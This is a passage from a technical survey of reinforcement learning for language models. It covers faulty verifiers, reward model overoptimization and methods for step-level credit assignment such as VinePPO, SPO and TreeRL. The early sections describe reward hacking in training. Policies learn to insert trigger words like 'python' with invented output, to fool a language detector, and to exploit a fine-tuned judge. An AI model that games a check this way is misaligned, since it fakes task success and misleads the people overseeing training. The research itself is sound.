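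The error rate then changes during training. If 5% of wrong answers contain the phrase when training starts, the false-positive rate is 0.05 and Youden's $J$ is 0.95. If the policy learns to write the phrase in every answer, the false-positive rate rises to 1 and $J$ falls to 0, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can always check. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect verifier and trained two models for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 problems per step. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 new problems.

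| What the verifier gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| rejects answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| accepts results within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
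| accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and patterned false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected answers that used a certain formula bracket, the policy stopped using the bracket and then learned normally. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified, and both then improved. But some of these runs had not caught up by the end. OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. A policy also can't avoid every false negative. For example, if a verifier rejects all answers in one subject, the policy gets no learning signal from that subject.

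Learning plateaued when approximate results were accepted. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. Some of the earlier improvement may only reflect less random sampling, because the untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3% at a sampling temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.

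The keyword "python" caused a collapse in which the policy began to write code-like text followed by an invented output. With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy only leveled off. Neither keyword creates false negatives, so $J$ never drops below zero. The analysis in *Rate or Fate?* rules out a collapse when $J$ is not below zero, but it assumes that the verifier accepts all wrong answers at the same rate.

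The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome of training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate results that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only values on one side of the correct one. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the outcome worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed every estimate in the same direction.

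Another experiment used a verifier that accepted any answer whose length fell within a set interval. The policy had trouble producing answers within most intervals, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3, and the errors only delayed training. Intervals around 300 tokens harmed training more, most likely because answers settled near that length even with a perfect verifier.

### Which triggers do damage

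To find out why one keyword is worse than another, Egashira and colleagues measured how often each trigger appeared before training and its "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. The conditional advantage is positive if those answers are right more often than others. They then trained OLMo in 51 runs of up to 300 steps, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes.

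| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | to repeat the prompt |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | to use the phrase at each addition |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | to answer correctly without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | to use the phrase in correct answers |

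Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse when they were frequent. When they were rare, they died out, because the correct answers that training also rewarded seldom contained them. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and caused a plateau, whether they were rare or frequent at first.

Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency, but the four runs don't fit a simple product. "To the result" has the largest product (0.033) and reduced accuracy by roughly a quarter, while "reason step by" has a product of half that magnitude (−0.017) and removed nearly all of it. The initial frequency and the sign of the conditional advantage both matter, but they have to be considered separately.

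The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, Qwen started to collapse but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the keyword. The average rewards would explain this. A wrong answer with the keyword earns 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earns an average reward equal to the policy's accuracy, so honest attempts earn more once accuracy passes 80%. If the keyword always works, an honest attempt can never earn more.

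The effect also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training and learned as if the verifier were perfect. But the same model collapsed with approximate results, which only caused a plateau in the base models.

Language-model judges also make errors that follow a pattern, and policies trained against them have collapsed in several experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed. They also report that a judge fine-tuned to check answers was exploitable, and that its reward diverged from true accuracy near step 450. That judge had been more accurate than a rule checker on a fixed set of answers, but training moves the policy toward whatever answers a judge gets wrong.

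### When the policy doesn't exploit the pattern

A weak set of unit tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors follow a pattern. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much this matters and preregistered the main hypotheses. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used a separate set of about 105 generated tests per problem.

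Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the larger test set. On 292 held-out problems, the models trained with the larger set were only 0.20 points more accurate, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The held-out problems were also graded with the larger kind of test set, which should if anything favor the models trained with it. In the runs with the original tests, the share of rewarded programs that were false positives barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

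The policy seems to have kept making its old mistakes without learning new ones. Zhang examined 11 problems with persistent false positives and sampled programs from the untrained models. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' false positives as of the trained models'. This probably differs from the "python" case because each wrong program fits only one problem, while a keyword is rewarded on all of them.

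The errors still diverted some credit. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantages went to wrong code (or to code that the larger test set wrongly rejected). Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no increase in such groups, although only one of the two tests was sensitive enough to be convincing. There might be more errors to exploit with larger models and longer programs.

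Wrong reference answers cause gradual harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems, using the model's own wrong answers as labels. Such a label rejects the right answer and rewards a mistake the policy already tends to make, whereas a weak test suite still rewards correct programs.

Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% of labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were. Training entirely on wrong labels worked no better than rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in a box. Yet the average training reward was 149% higher than with clean labels, because the policy could easily reproduce its own mistakes. The trained policy solved slightly more problems than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem,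 but its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower when they had several attempts, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

Wrong labels also shortened answers, by 5.2% to 23.9% overall. On AIME problems, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with clean labels to 932 with all labels wrong. With only 10% of labels wrong, it fell by 76 tokens. Zhu and Kang conclude that wrong labels discourage long reasoning. GRPO's preference for short accepted answers could contribute, but it is probably not the main cause, because Dr. GRPO did not consistently produce longer answers than GRPO when half the labels were wrong.

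Changing the training method didn't solve the problem. With half the labels wrong, five alternatives to plain GRPO all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. One was the forward correction, which Zhu and Kang gave the true error rates. That correction assumes the verifier rejects correct answers at the same rate on every problem, but here it rejects all of them on some problems and none on others.

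### Overoptimizing a reward model

Errors in a learned outcome reward model follow patterns too, since its score depends on features of the text that only partly correlate with quality. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies on other reward models that imitated it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. This is overoptimization, in which raising the measured reward lowers the true one.

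If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the change in gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient). The curve peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and returns to zero at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. All the improvement is therefore gone when $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, or when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

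*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted their win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. The effect of the amount of preference data is still unclear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no clean law for it.

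### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

These curves describe the combined effect of all of a reward model's errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which individual errors matter. They treat each complete answer $y$ as a single choice with a logit $z(y)$, a number that determines its probability through the softmax function. The logit is a linear function of a feature vector $\phi(y)$. Under exact gradient training it changes at the rate

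$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{y' \ne y} \pi(y')A(y')\,\langle \phi(y'), \phi(y)\rangle$$

Here $A(y)$ is the answer's score minus the policy's average score. The inner product in the sum measures how similar two answers are, so an answer also rises when training reinforces answers like it. If the answers' feature vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the sum reduces to $\pi(y)A(y)$.

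Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a probability of 0.10, and many bad answers score −1 and share the remaining probability. The average score is −0.80. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.80 = 0.018$ and the mediocre answer's at $0.10 \times 1.60 = 0.16$, about nine times as fast. If the mediocre answer takes nearly all the probability and the best answer's probability drops to 0.001, the average score is 0.80. The best answer's logit then rises at a rate of only 0.0002, and training stalls.

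If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer a score of −1, the average reward is −0.98. The best answer's logit then rises at a rate of 0.0198 and the mediocre answer's falls, so the error helps the policy move directly toward the best answer.

| True quality of the answer | Score it receives | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| bad | higher than the best answer's | harmful: the policy moves to the bad answer |
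| bad, but more probable than the best answer | between the policy's average and the best answer's score | harmful: the policy stalls on it |
| anything but the best | below the policy's initial average | benign: the answer attracts little probability |
| any, but very improbable | wrong in either direction | benign: the answer barely affects training |
| mediocre, but more probable than the best answer | low | beneficial: the policy doesn't stall on it |

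Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability $\pi_0$ shrinks, but the proportional delay may be modest. Their lower bound on the time with the mediocre answer grows as $\pi_0^{-14/13}$, and their upper bound without it grows as $\pi_0^{-1}$. Ignoring constants, the bounds differ by a factor of only about 3 when $\pi_0$ is one in a million.

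Errors on improbable answers matter little because $\pi(y)$ multiplies the advantage, but the proof of this covers only a very short period. With feature vectors of length 1 and scores that are off by 2, it guarantees that the policy stays within 1% of the one trained on true rewards up to time $T$ only if the affected answers start with a total probability below $0.01\,e^{-10T}$. For $T = 1$, this bound is less than one in two million. At the initial rate in the example, even the mediocre answer's logit would rise by only 0.16 by then.

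The theory also considers a single prompt, so it can't represent a keyword that is rewarded on every problem. Its other simplifications are a linear softmax policy and exact gradients, with no sampling noise. The similarity term may explain why rare triggers spread in the arithmetic experiments when their conditional advantage was positive. Answers containing them resembled right answers, and training reinforced both. Similarity can also weaken the stalling effect, because making a mediocre answer more likely makes the best answer more likely too if the two have much in common.

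Shang and colleagues tested the idea about mediocre answers by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that set two formal constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while a policy trained with the strict reward learned both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed. If the policy almost never produces a fully correct answer, partial credit may be the only signal.

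Shang and colleagues' tests of reward models gave weaker support. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model to measure true quality. Reward models are usually evaluated by ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which they score the preferred answer above the others. Shang and colleagues changed this measure to ignore mistakes in which the other answers still scored below the policy's average. The new measure typically predicted the policy's improvement better, but its rank correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Neither measure was reliable enough for choosing the best of these reward models. Giving less weight to mistakes on improbable answers did not consistently help.

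### Filtering, KL penalties and fresh verifiers

One remedy is to train less on scores that are probably wrong. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* that a reward model for code was less reliable for middling scores than for high or low ones. Their method samples several answers to a prompt, ranks them by score, and trains on only some of them. The table compares three selection rules with PPO for a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three programming benchmarks.

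| Answers used for training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| one per prompt | 78.1% | 73.8% | 25.2% |
| several, unfiltered | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| the best only | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| half the best, half random others | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| half the best, half the worst | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

Sampling several answers accounts for about half of the improvement over ordinary PPO. The rest is small. On HumanEval, the best filter adds 2.7 points, which is four or five of the 164 problems. The comparison also uses whichever checkpoint of each method scored best on the benchmark. Training only on the top answers worked badly, evidently because the policy also has to train on bad ones.

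Filtering may help for reasons other than removing unreliable scores. It also beat ordinary PPO, by 1.7 and 0.4 points on two sets of school mathematics problems, when the reward came from comparing the final answer with the reference. Ordinary PPO used one answer per prompt in those tests, so the extra samples may have helped. Keeping the best and worst answers also removes the mediocre ones, and Shang and colleagues' theory gives a separate reason to do that. Filtering doesn't help once a policy has learned to exploit the reward model, because the answers that exploit it get high scores and pass the filter.

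A KL penalty is the standard defense against overoptimization, as Zhang and colleagues note, because it limits how far a policy can move from the reference model. Choosing its strength still requires a trusted measure of quality to find where quality peaks. The penalty also can't distinguish right answers from exploits. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no division by the standard deviation, training settles where any two accepted answers, right or wrong, keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model.

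If the reference model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and writes a wrong answer containing an exploitable trigger 1% of the time, right answers stay 20 times as common as exploits. On a harder problem, where it answers correctly 0.1% of the time and the exploit rate is still 1%, exploits end up ten times as common as right answers. The penalty protects least against exploits on the problems the policy can't yet solve. A stronger penalty doesn't change these ratios, but it leaves more probability on rejected answers.

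Retraining the verifier can reduce the errors themselves. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that retrained a judge on the outputs that had fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and retraining prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. A new search still found outputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, so one round of retraining isn't enough.

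Occasional access to a trusted verifier also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier at every tenth step, most of the errors that had caused plateaus only delayed learning. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so only the perfect verifier still guided training.

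When tests and labels are fixed, a trainer can look for errors before the run. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted where false positives would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives, although the main benefit would probably be a more accurate training reward, since the held-out difference was small.

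Correcting labels had a larger effect on accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training problems from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected set raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points compared with training on the original.

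## Estimating step credit by sampling continuations

Ideal credit depends on the values of prefixes, which nobody knows exactly. The most direct way to estimate a value is to let the policy finish the answer several times from the same prefix and count how often it succeeds. This is called Monte Carlo estimation, and it takes four steps:

1. Sample an answer and choose the points at which to cut it.
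2. Feed the prefix before each cut to the policy and sample $K$ continuations.
3. Take the share of continuations that the verifier accepts as the value at that cut.
4. Give every token in a segment the change in value from its start to its end.

The table applies this to the six-step wrong answer from the discussion of ideal credit, with cuts after steps 2 and 4 and made-up counts for $K = 9$.

| Segment | Value before | Value after | Estimated credit | Ideal credit |
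|---|---|---|---|---|
| steps 1–2 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | +0.22 | +0.3 |
| steps 3–4 | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | −0.67 | −0.6 |
| steps 5–6 | 1 of 9 | 0 (the answer is wrong) | −0.11 | −0.2 |

The last value needs no sampling, because the verifier has already marked the answer. Credit is still uniform within a segment, so step 3, which only copies out the equation, gets the same −0.67 as the slip in step 4. (Developers also use such counts to label training data for models that score steps.)

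### How large the sampling error is

If the true value is $V$, the estimate from $K$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. At $V = 0.5$, this is 0.25 for $K = 4$ and 0.17 for $K = 9$. A segment's credit is the difference between two such estimates, which raises the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to 0.35 and 0.24.

To distinguish a change of 0.1 from zero at two standard errors, a trainer needs a standard error of 0.05. Setting $2 \times 0.25/K = 0.05^2$ gives $K = 200$ continuations per cut, or 1,800 for an answer with nine cuts. The error is smaller when the value is near 0 or 1. For example, nine continuations estimate a value of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.07.

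Nine continuations are therefore too few to judge a single step, but they can still improve training. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO* that the estimates are right on average for any $K$, so the expected gradient is the same as with exact values. The estimation errors only add noise to the gradient, and uniform credit also produces noisy gradients.

When the policy solves a problem half the time, uniform credit gives a segment that contributes nothing +0.5 or −0.5, which is 0.25 when squared. If the value stays at 0.5 across the segment, the squared credit from nine continuations at each end averages $2 \times 0.25/9 = 0.056$, less than a quarter as much. With two continuations at each end, the noise equals that of uniform credit, and with one it is twice as large.

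Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise further. Suppose 22 answers in a batch contain a similar mistake with the same ideal credit. Sampling nine continuations on each side of every mistake then estimates the average credit about as precisely as sampling 200 on each side of a single mistake.

### VinePPO

VinePPO is PPO with the critic replaced by sampled continuations. It splits each answer at the boundaries of reasoning steps, such as line breaks, and by default samples nine continuations from each split. It trains only on the original answers and discards the continuations, because crediting their tokens would require sampling more continuations.

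Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and on MATH, with eight answers per problem. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and three other methods for both models and on both datasets. On MATH, it reached PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer steps with the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer with the larger one. Sampling increased the average step time from 80 to 380 seconds for the smaller model and from 312 to 583 seconds for the larger. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that VinePPO still needed 3.0 times less total time with the smaller model and 1.51 times less with the larger, although the average step times imply a factor of only about 1.9 for the smaller model.

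Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy each time. The estimates themselves were checked against results from 256 sampled continuations per prefix, which were treated as the true values. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of these values 70% to 90% of the time, mostly because many prefixes had a nearly certain outcome. When the true value is 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations can't be within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9.

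Individual credits can still be informative. One problem gives $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The policy set out to find $f(4)$ instead of the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, and that step got −0.6. But in another answer, two steps in adding fractions got −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained a mistake or an insight. Underestimating the value at the cut between them could explain this, because it would lower the first step's credit and raise the second's by the same amount.

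### Where to cut

A token that the policy was almost certain to write can't raise the value much, so a cut on either side of it is usually wasted. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore places cuts by counting uncertain tokens, those with a probability below 0.9. The version for short answers, SPO-chain, starts a new segment after every five uncertain tokens and samples nine continuations at each cut. In one of the paper's examples, the policy multiplied the price of a maple tree by 600 instead of 24, and the first digit of 600 was an uncertain token.

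With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, these cuts worked better than line breaks or equal-length segments. Cutting after every two uncertain tokens worked slightly better than cutting after every five, and cutting after every 100 worked much worse.

SPO-chain also applies the credit only to the uncertain tokens and masks the rest out of the loss. Guo and colleagues tested this masking separately, and it accounts for much of the method's lead over GRPO.

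| Method | All tokens trained | Only uncertain tokens trained |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Sampling continuations adds 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. Masking needs no extra generation, so a trainer could try it first.

### Training on the continuations

Discarding the continuations wastes a lot of text when answers are long. A tree avoids this by also using every continuation for training. SPO-tree samples six opening segments for a problem, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete answers. A segment's value is the average reward of the answers that contain it, and its credit is that value minus the average for its siblings, the segments that start from the same prefix.

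Answers in a tree aren't independent. The value of an opening segment is estimated from 36 answers, but they share only six middle segments. If the middle segment determines the outcome, the 36 answers provide no more information about that value than six independent ones.

Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, limiting the text first to 2,000 tokens and then to 4,000. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 at different limits.

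| Limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO nearly disappears when the model is allowed longer answers. On AIME 2024, both methods scored 33.3% at the longest limit. SPO-tree seems to have helped the model reach answers in fewer tokens more than it helped it solve new problems.

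*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) branches answers at the tokens where the policy was least certain. It starts with six answers, chooses two tokens in each, and samples two new continuations from each token. This gives 30 answers for about 22,000 generated tokens, compared with 20,000 for 16 independent answers. At least one of the 30 answers was right on 56.9% of 500 competition problems, compared with 52.4% for the 16 independent answers and 54.8% for trees with random branch points.

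TreeRL computes a step's credit by adding two differences, the step's value minus the average for the problem and the step's value minus the preceding step's value. For the slip in the six-step answer, this gives $(0.2 - 0.5) + (0.2 - 0.8) = -0.9$. The harmless "so" that follows still gets −0.3 from the first term. Because early steps belong to several answers and would be trained on repeatedly, the method divides their credit by the square root of the number of answers that share them.

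Hou and colleagues compared TreeRL with training on 16 independent answers per problem. The average over six benchmarks rose from 41.6% to 44.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, from 27.2% to 29.3% for GLM4-9B, and from 64.5% to 65.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Training on more answers per problem probably explains much of the gain. When they kept the step credit but trained the Qwen model on only 16 of TreeRL's 30 answers per problem, the average was 41.3%, no better than with independent answers. Removing the comparison with the preceding step lowered the average by 1.3 points. Generating the trees took about twice as long as sampling independent answers.

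A group of ordinary GRPO answers already forms a tree, since some of them begin with the same words. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use it in a method called TEMPO, which needs no extra generation. The value of a prefix is the average reward of the answers that share it, and the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R) + V_{t+1} - V_t}{\text{std}(R)}$$

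The estimated value changes only where answers diverge. Elsewhere the formula reduces to GRPO, so the noise of uniform credit remains. A tree with $G$ complete answers has at most $2(G-1)$ tokens directly after a branch point, so 16 answers can correct the credit of at most 30 tokens. Independent answers also tend to diverge early, often only in wording, and from then on each value estimate is the reward of a single answer.

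TEMPO nevertheless did better than GRPO and PPO on all six benchmarks in mathematics and medicine. With Qwen3-1.7B, it scored 87.0% on MATH, compared with 82.4% for GRPO and 81.6% for PPO. With Qwen3-4B, the scores were 91.0%, 87.6% and 87.4%, in the same order. These are large gains for a change to so few tokens. Tran and colleagues attribute them to credit at decisive choices, such as which formula to use. Applying the same corrections to random tokens instead would help test this explanation.

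All three tree methods average the results of the branches. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) also considers using the best branch. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time from some prefix, the expected average of six continuations is 0.2, but there is a 74% chance that at least one succeeds, making the best value 1. *OPTS-TTPO* proves that using the best branch amounts to the ordinary update plus an extra push toward prefixes from which the search found a better-than-average result. This can reinforce a promising start before the policy can reliably finish it, but the best value no longer estimates the current policy's value.

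### Restarting from a failed answer

Reset methods train on continuations without calculating a value at every cut. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) sample four answers from the prompt and four continuations from a prefix of a failed answer. They compare the continuations only with each other and exclude the shared prefix from the loss, so correct early steps aren't penalized for a later mistake. One version, RRPO, restarts from a random point. The other, SRPO, has the policy find the first wrong step in its failed answer and restarts just before that step.

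In theory, choosing the restart point can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If only a tenth of prefixes allow a clearly better next step, a trainer who can recognize them needs a hundredth as many samples, according to the paper's bounds. This assumes perfect recognition, but when Samanta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 check restart points on programming problems, about half came after the first mistake. At least one of four continuations succeeded for 28.7% of prefixes without mistakes and 16.3% of prefixes with them.

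They trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems, using about eight answers per problem for every method. Random restarts did about as well as GRPO. SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks for Qwen and six of ten for OLMo. But Qwen didn't improve on olympiad problems, scoring 26.0% before training, 25.0% with GRPO and 25.5% with SRPO. SRPO's largest gain over GRPO with Qwen was on physics questions, from 26.9% to 45.5%, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.8 points over three runs. Since training covered only mathematics, part of this gain may come from something other than better reasoning, such as following the answer format.

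### Proposing a better step

Continuations provide little information about problems that the policy almost never solves. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts, and gave the model a reference solution to help it find the first mistake in its own answer. Continuations succeeded 0.073% of the time from just before the mistake and 0.071% from just after it. The mistake's measured credit is close to zero because the policy's usual alternatives to that step also fail.

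Their method, intervention training, also has the model write a replacement for the wrong step. Continuations from the replacement succeeded 1.56% of the time. Without the reference solution, the rate was 0.17%, so most of the benefit came from information the policy normally lacks.

They then fine-tuned the model on the correct prefix followed by the replacement, using only replacements that had led to at least one success. After that, they trained it with GRPO for 400 steps. Fine-tuning on the rest of the successful answer as well nearly halved the number of problems the model could solve afterwards, which they attribute to reduced exploration. The table gives the average over four olympiad-level and competition benchmarks and the result on one of them, a set of 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench.

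| Training | Average of four benchmarks | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25.1% | 11.7% |
| GRPO | 32.0% | 23.5% |
| GRPO with hints from solutions | 29.9% | 16.9% |
| fine-tuning on solutions, then GRPO | 21.2% | 11.6% |
| intervention training, then GRPO | 34.9% | 25.6% |

Yang and colleagues report a larger lead over plain GRPO (33.7 to 28.3), but their average includes the training problems. They also emphasize a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but GRPO alone accounts for 11.8 of those points. Fine-tuning on complete solutions hurt performance, probably because the solutions were unlike what the model would write. The replacements were typically under 200 tokens long, in answers that averaged almost 7,000.

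### Why a restart may not be exact

Methods such as VinePPO restart the policy by feeding the prefix back in as text. During generation, the software stores intermediate results for each token. When it receives the prefix as a prompt, it recomputes those results for many tokens at once and adds the same numbers in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so the order slightly changes the sums and therefore the next-token probabilities. If two tokens have almost the same probability, the policy may pick a different one than before, which can change the rest of the answer.

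Some of this happens even when the software restores the stored results, because the rounding also depends on which other requests it processes at the same time. Matteson measured this effect by running twice from the stored state with the same random seeds. Across six setups with three models, 9% to 23% of the credit estimates changed sign between the two runs. Feeding the text back in raised that share by another 14 to 28 percentage points, and only this increase counts against the method.

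When the number of continuations $K$ rose from 4 to 16, the overlap between the tokens selected as critical after the two kinds of restart increased from 68% to 90%, but the noise floor for signs didn't fall.

This noise matters little for training, since a trainer draws new random continuations anyway. Matteson recommends that studies of individual tokens restore the stored state or use routines with consistent rounding, and report the noise floor.

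The repeated runs share their random seeds, so the floor leaves out most of the ordinary sampling error. To include it, one can split independently sampled continuations into two halves and compare the credit estimates from each. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which studies credit in teams of language-model agents, uses a split-half measure of this kind. It also notes that restoring an agent's text doesn't restore its external environment. If the agent has deleted a file, the trainer has to restore the file before sampling another continuation.

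## Using a learned value model on long answers

Instead of sampling continuations, a trainer can have a critic predict the value before every token in one pass over the answer. The change between neighboring predictions is called a temporal difference:

$$\delta_t = \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{V}_t$$

Here $\hat{V}_t$ is the critic's prediction just before token $y_t$, and $\hat{V}_{T+1}$ is the actual reward $R$. If the predictions were exact, $\delta_t$ would be the token's ideal credit.

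### What lambda trades

PPO normally turns these differences into advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds a token's own difference to the later ones with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, a token's advantage is just its own difference. When $\lambda$ is 1, the differences sum to $R - \hat{V}_t$, and the critic serves only as a baseline. The table shows the advantages for the six-step wrong answer, assuming exact predictions.

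| Step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. restates the problem | 0 | +0.07 | −0.38 | −0.5 |
| 2. sets up the right equation | +0.3 | +0.14 | −0.40 | −0.5 |
| 3. copies the equation out | 0 | −0.33 | −0.74 | −0.8 |
| 4. makes a multiplication slip | −0.6 | −0.65 | −0.78 | −0.8 |
| 5. writes "so" | 0 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.2 |
| 6. states the wrong result | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

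At $\lambda = 0.95$, much of the blame for the slip falls on the good equation in step 2, which came before it. With exact predictions this is only noise, but the amount of noise depends heavily on $\lambda$. At 0.95, the sum of an answer's squared advantages averages at most $\text{Var}(R)/(1-\lambda^2)$, about ten times the minimum, however long the answer is. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum for a 1,000-token answer whose credit is spread evenly is about 500 times the minimum, half as much as with uniform credit.

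With a perfect critic, a low $\lambda$ would therefore be best. But real critics make errors, and any $\lambda$ below 1 makes the advantage depend on their predictions for later prefixes (bootstrapping). Errors in those predictions bias the gradient, whereas with $\lambda = 1$ the critic's errors only add noise.

### How the final reward fades

The final reward enters $\hat{A}_t$ with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight halves about every 14 tokens, falling to 0.006 at 100 tokens from the end and $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000. The credit of an early token in a long answer therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. If the policy makes a wrong assumption at token 200 and the critic's prediction drops only at token 600, almost none of that drop counts against that assumption.

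The critic's training has the same problem. Its usual target is $\hat{A}_t + \hat{V}_t$, which for early tokens is an average of the critic's own later predictions, so information about the outcome takes many updates to reach the start of the answer.

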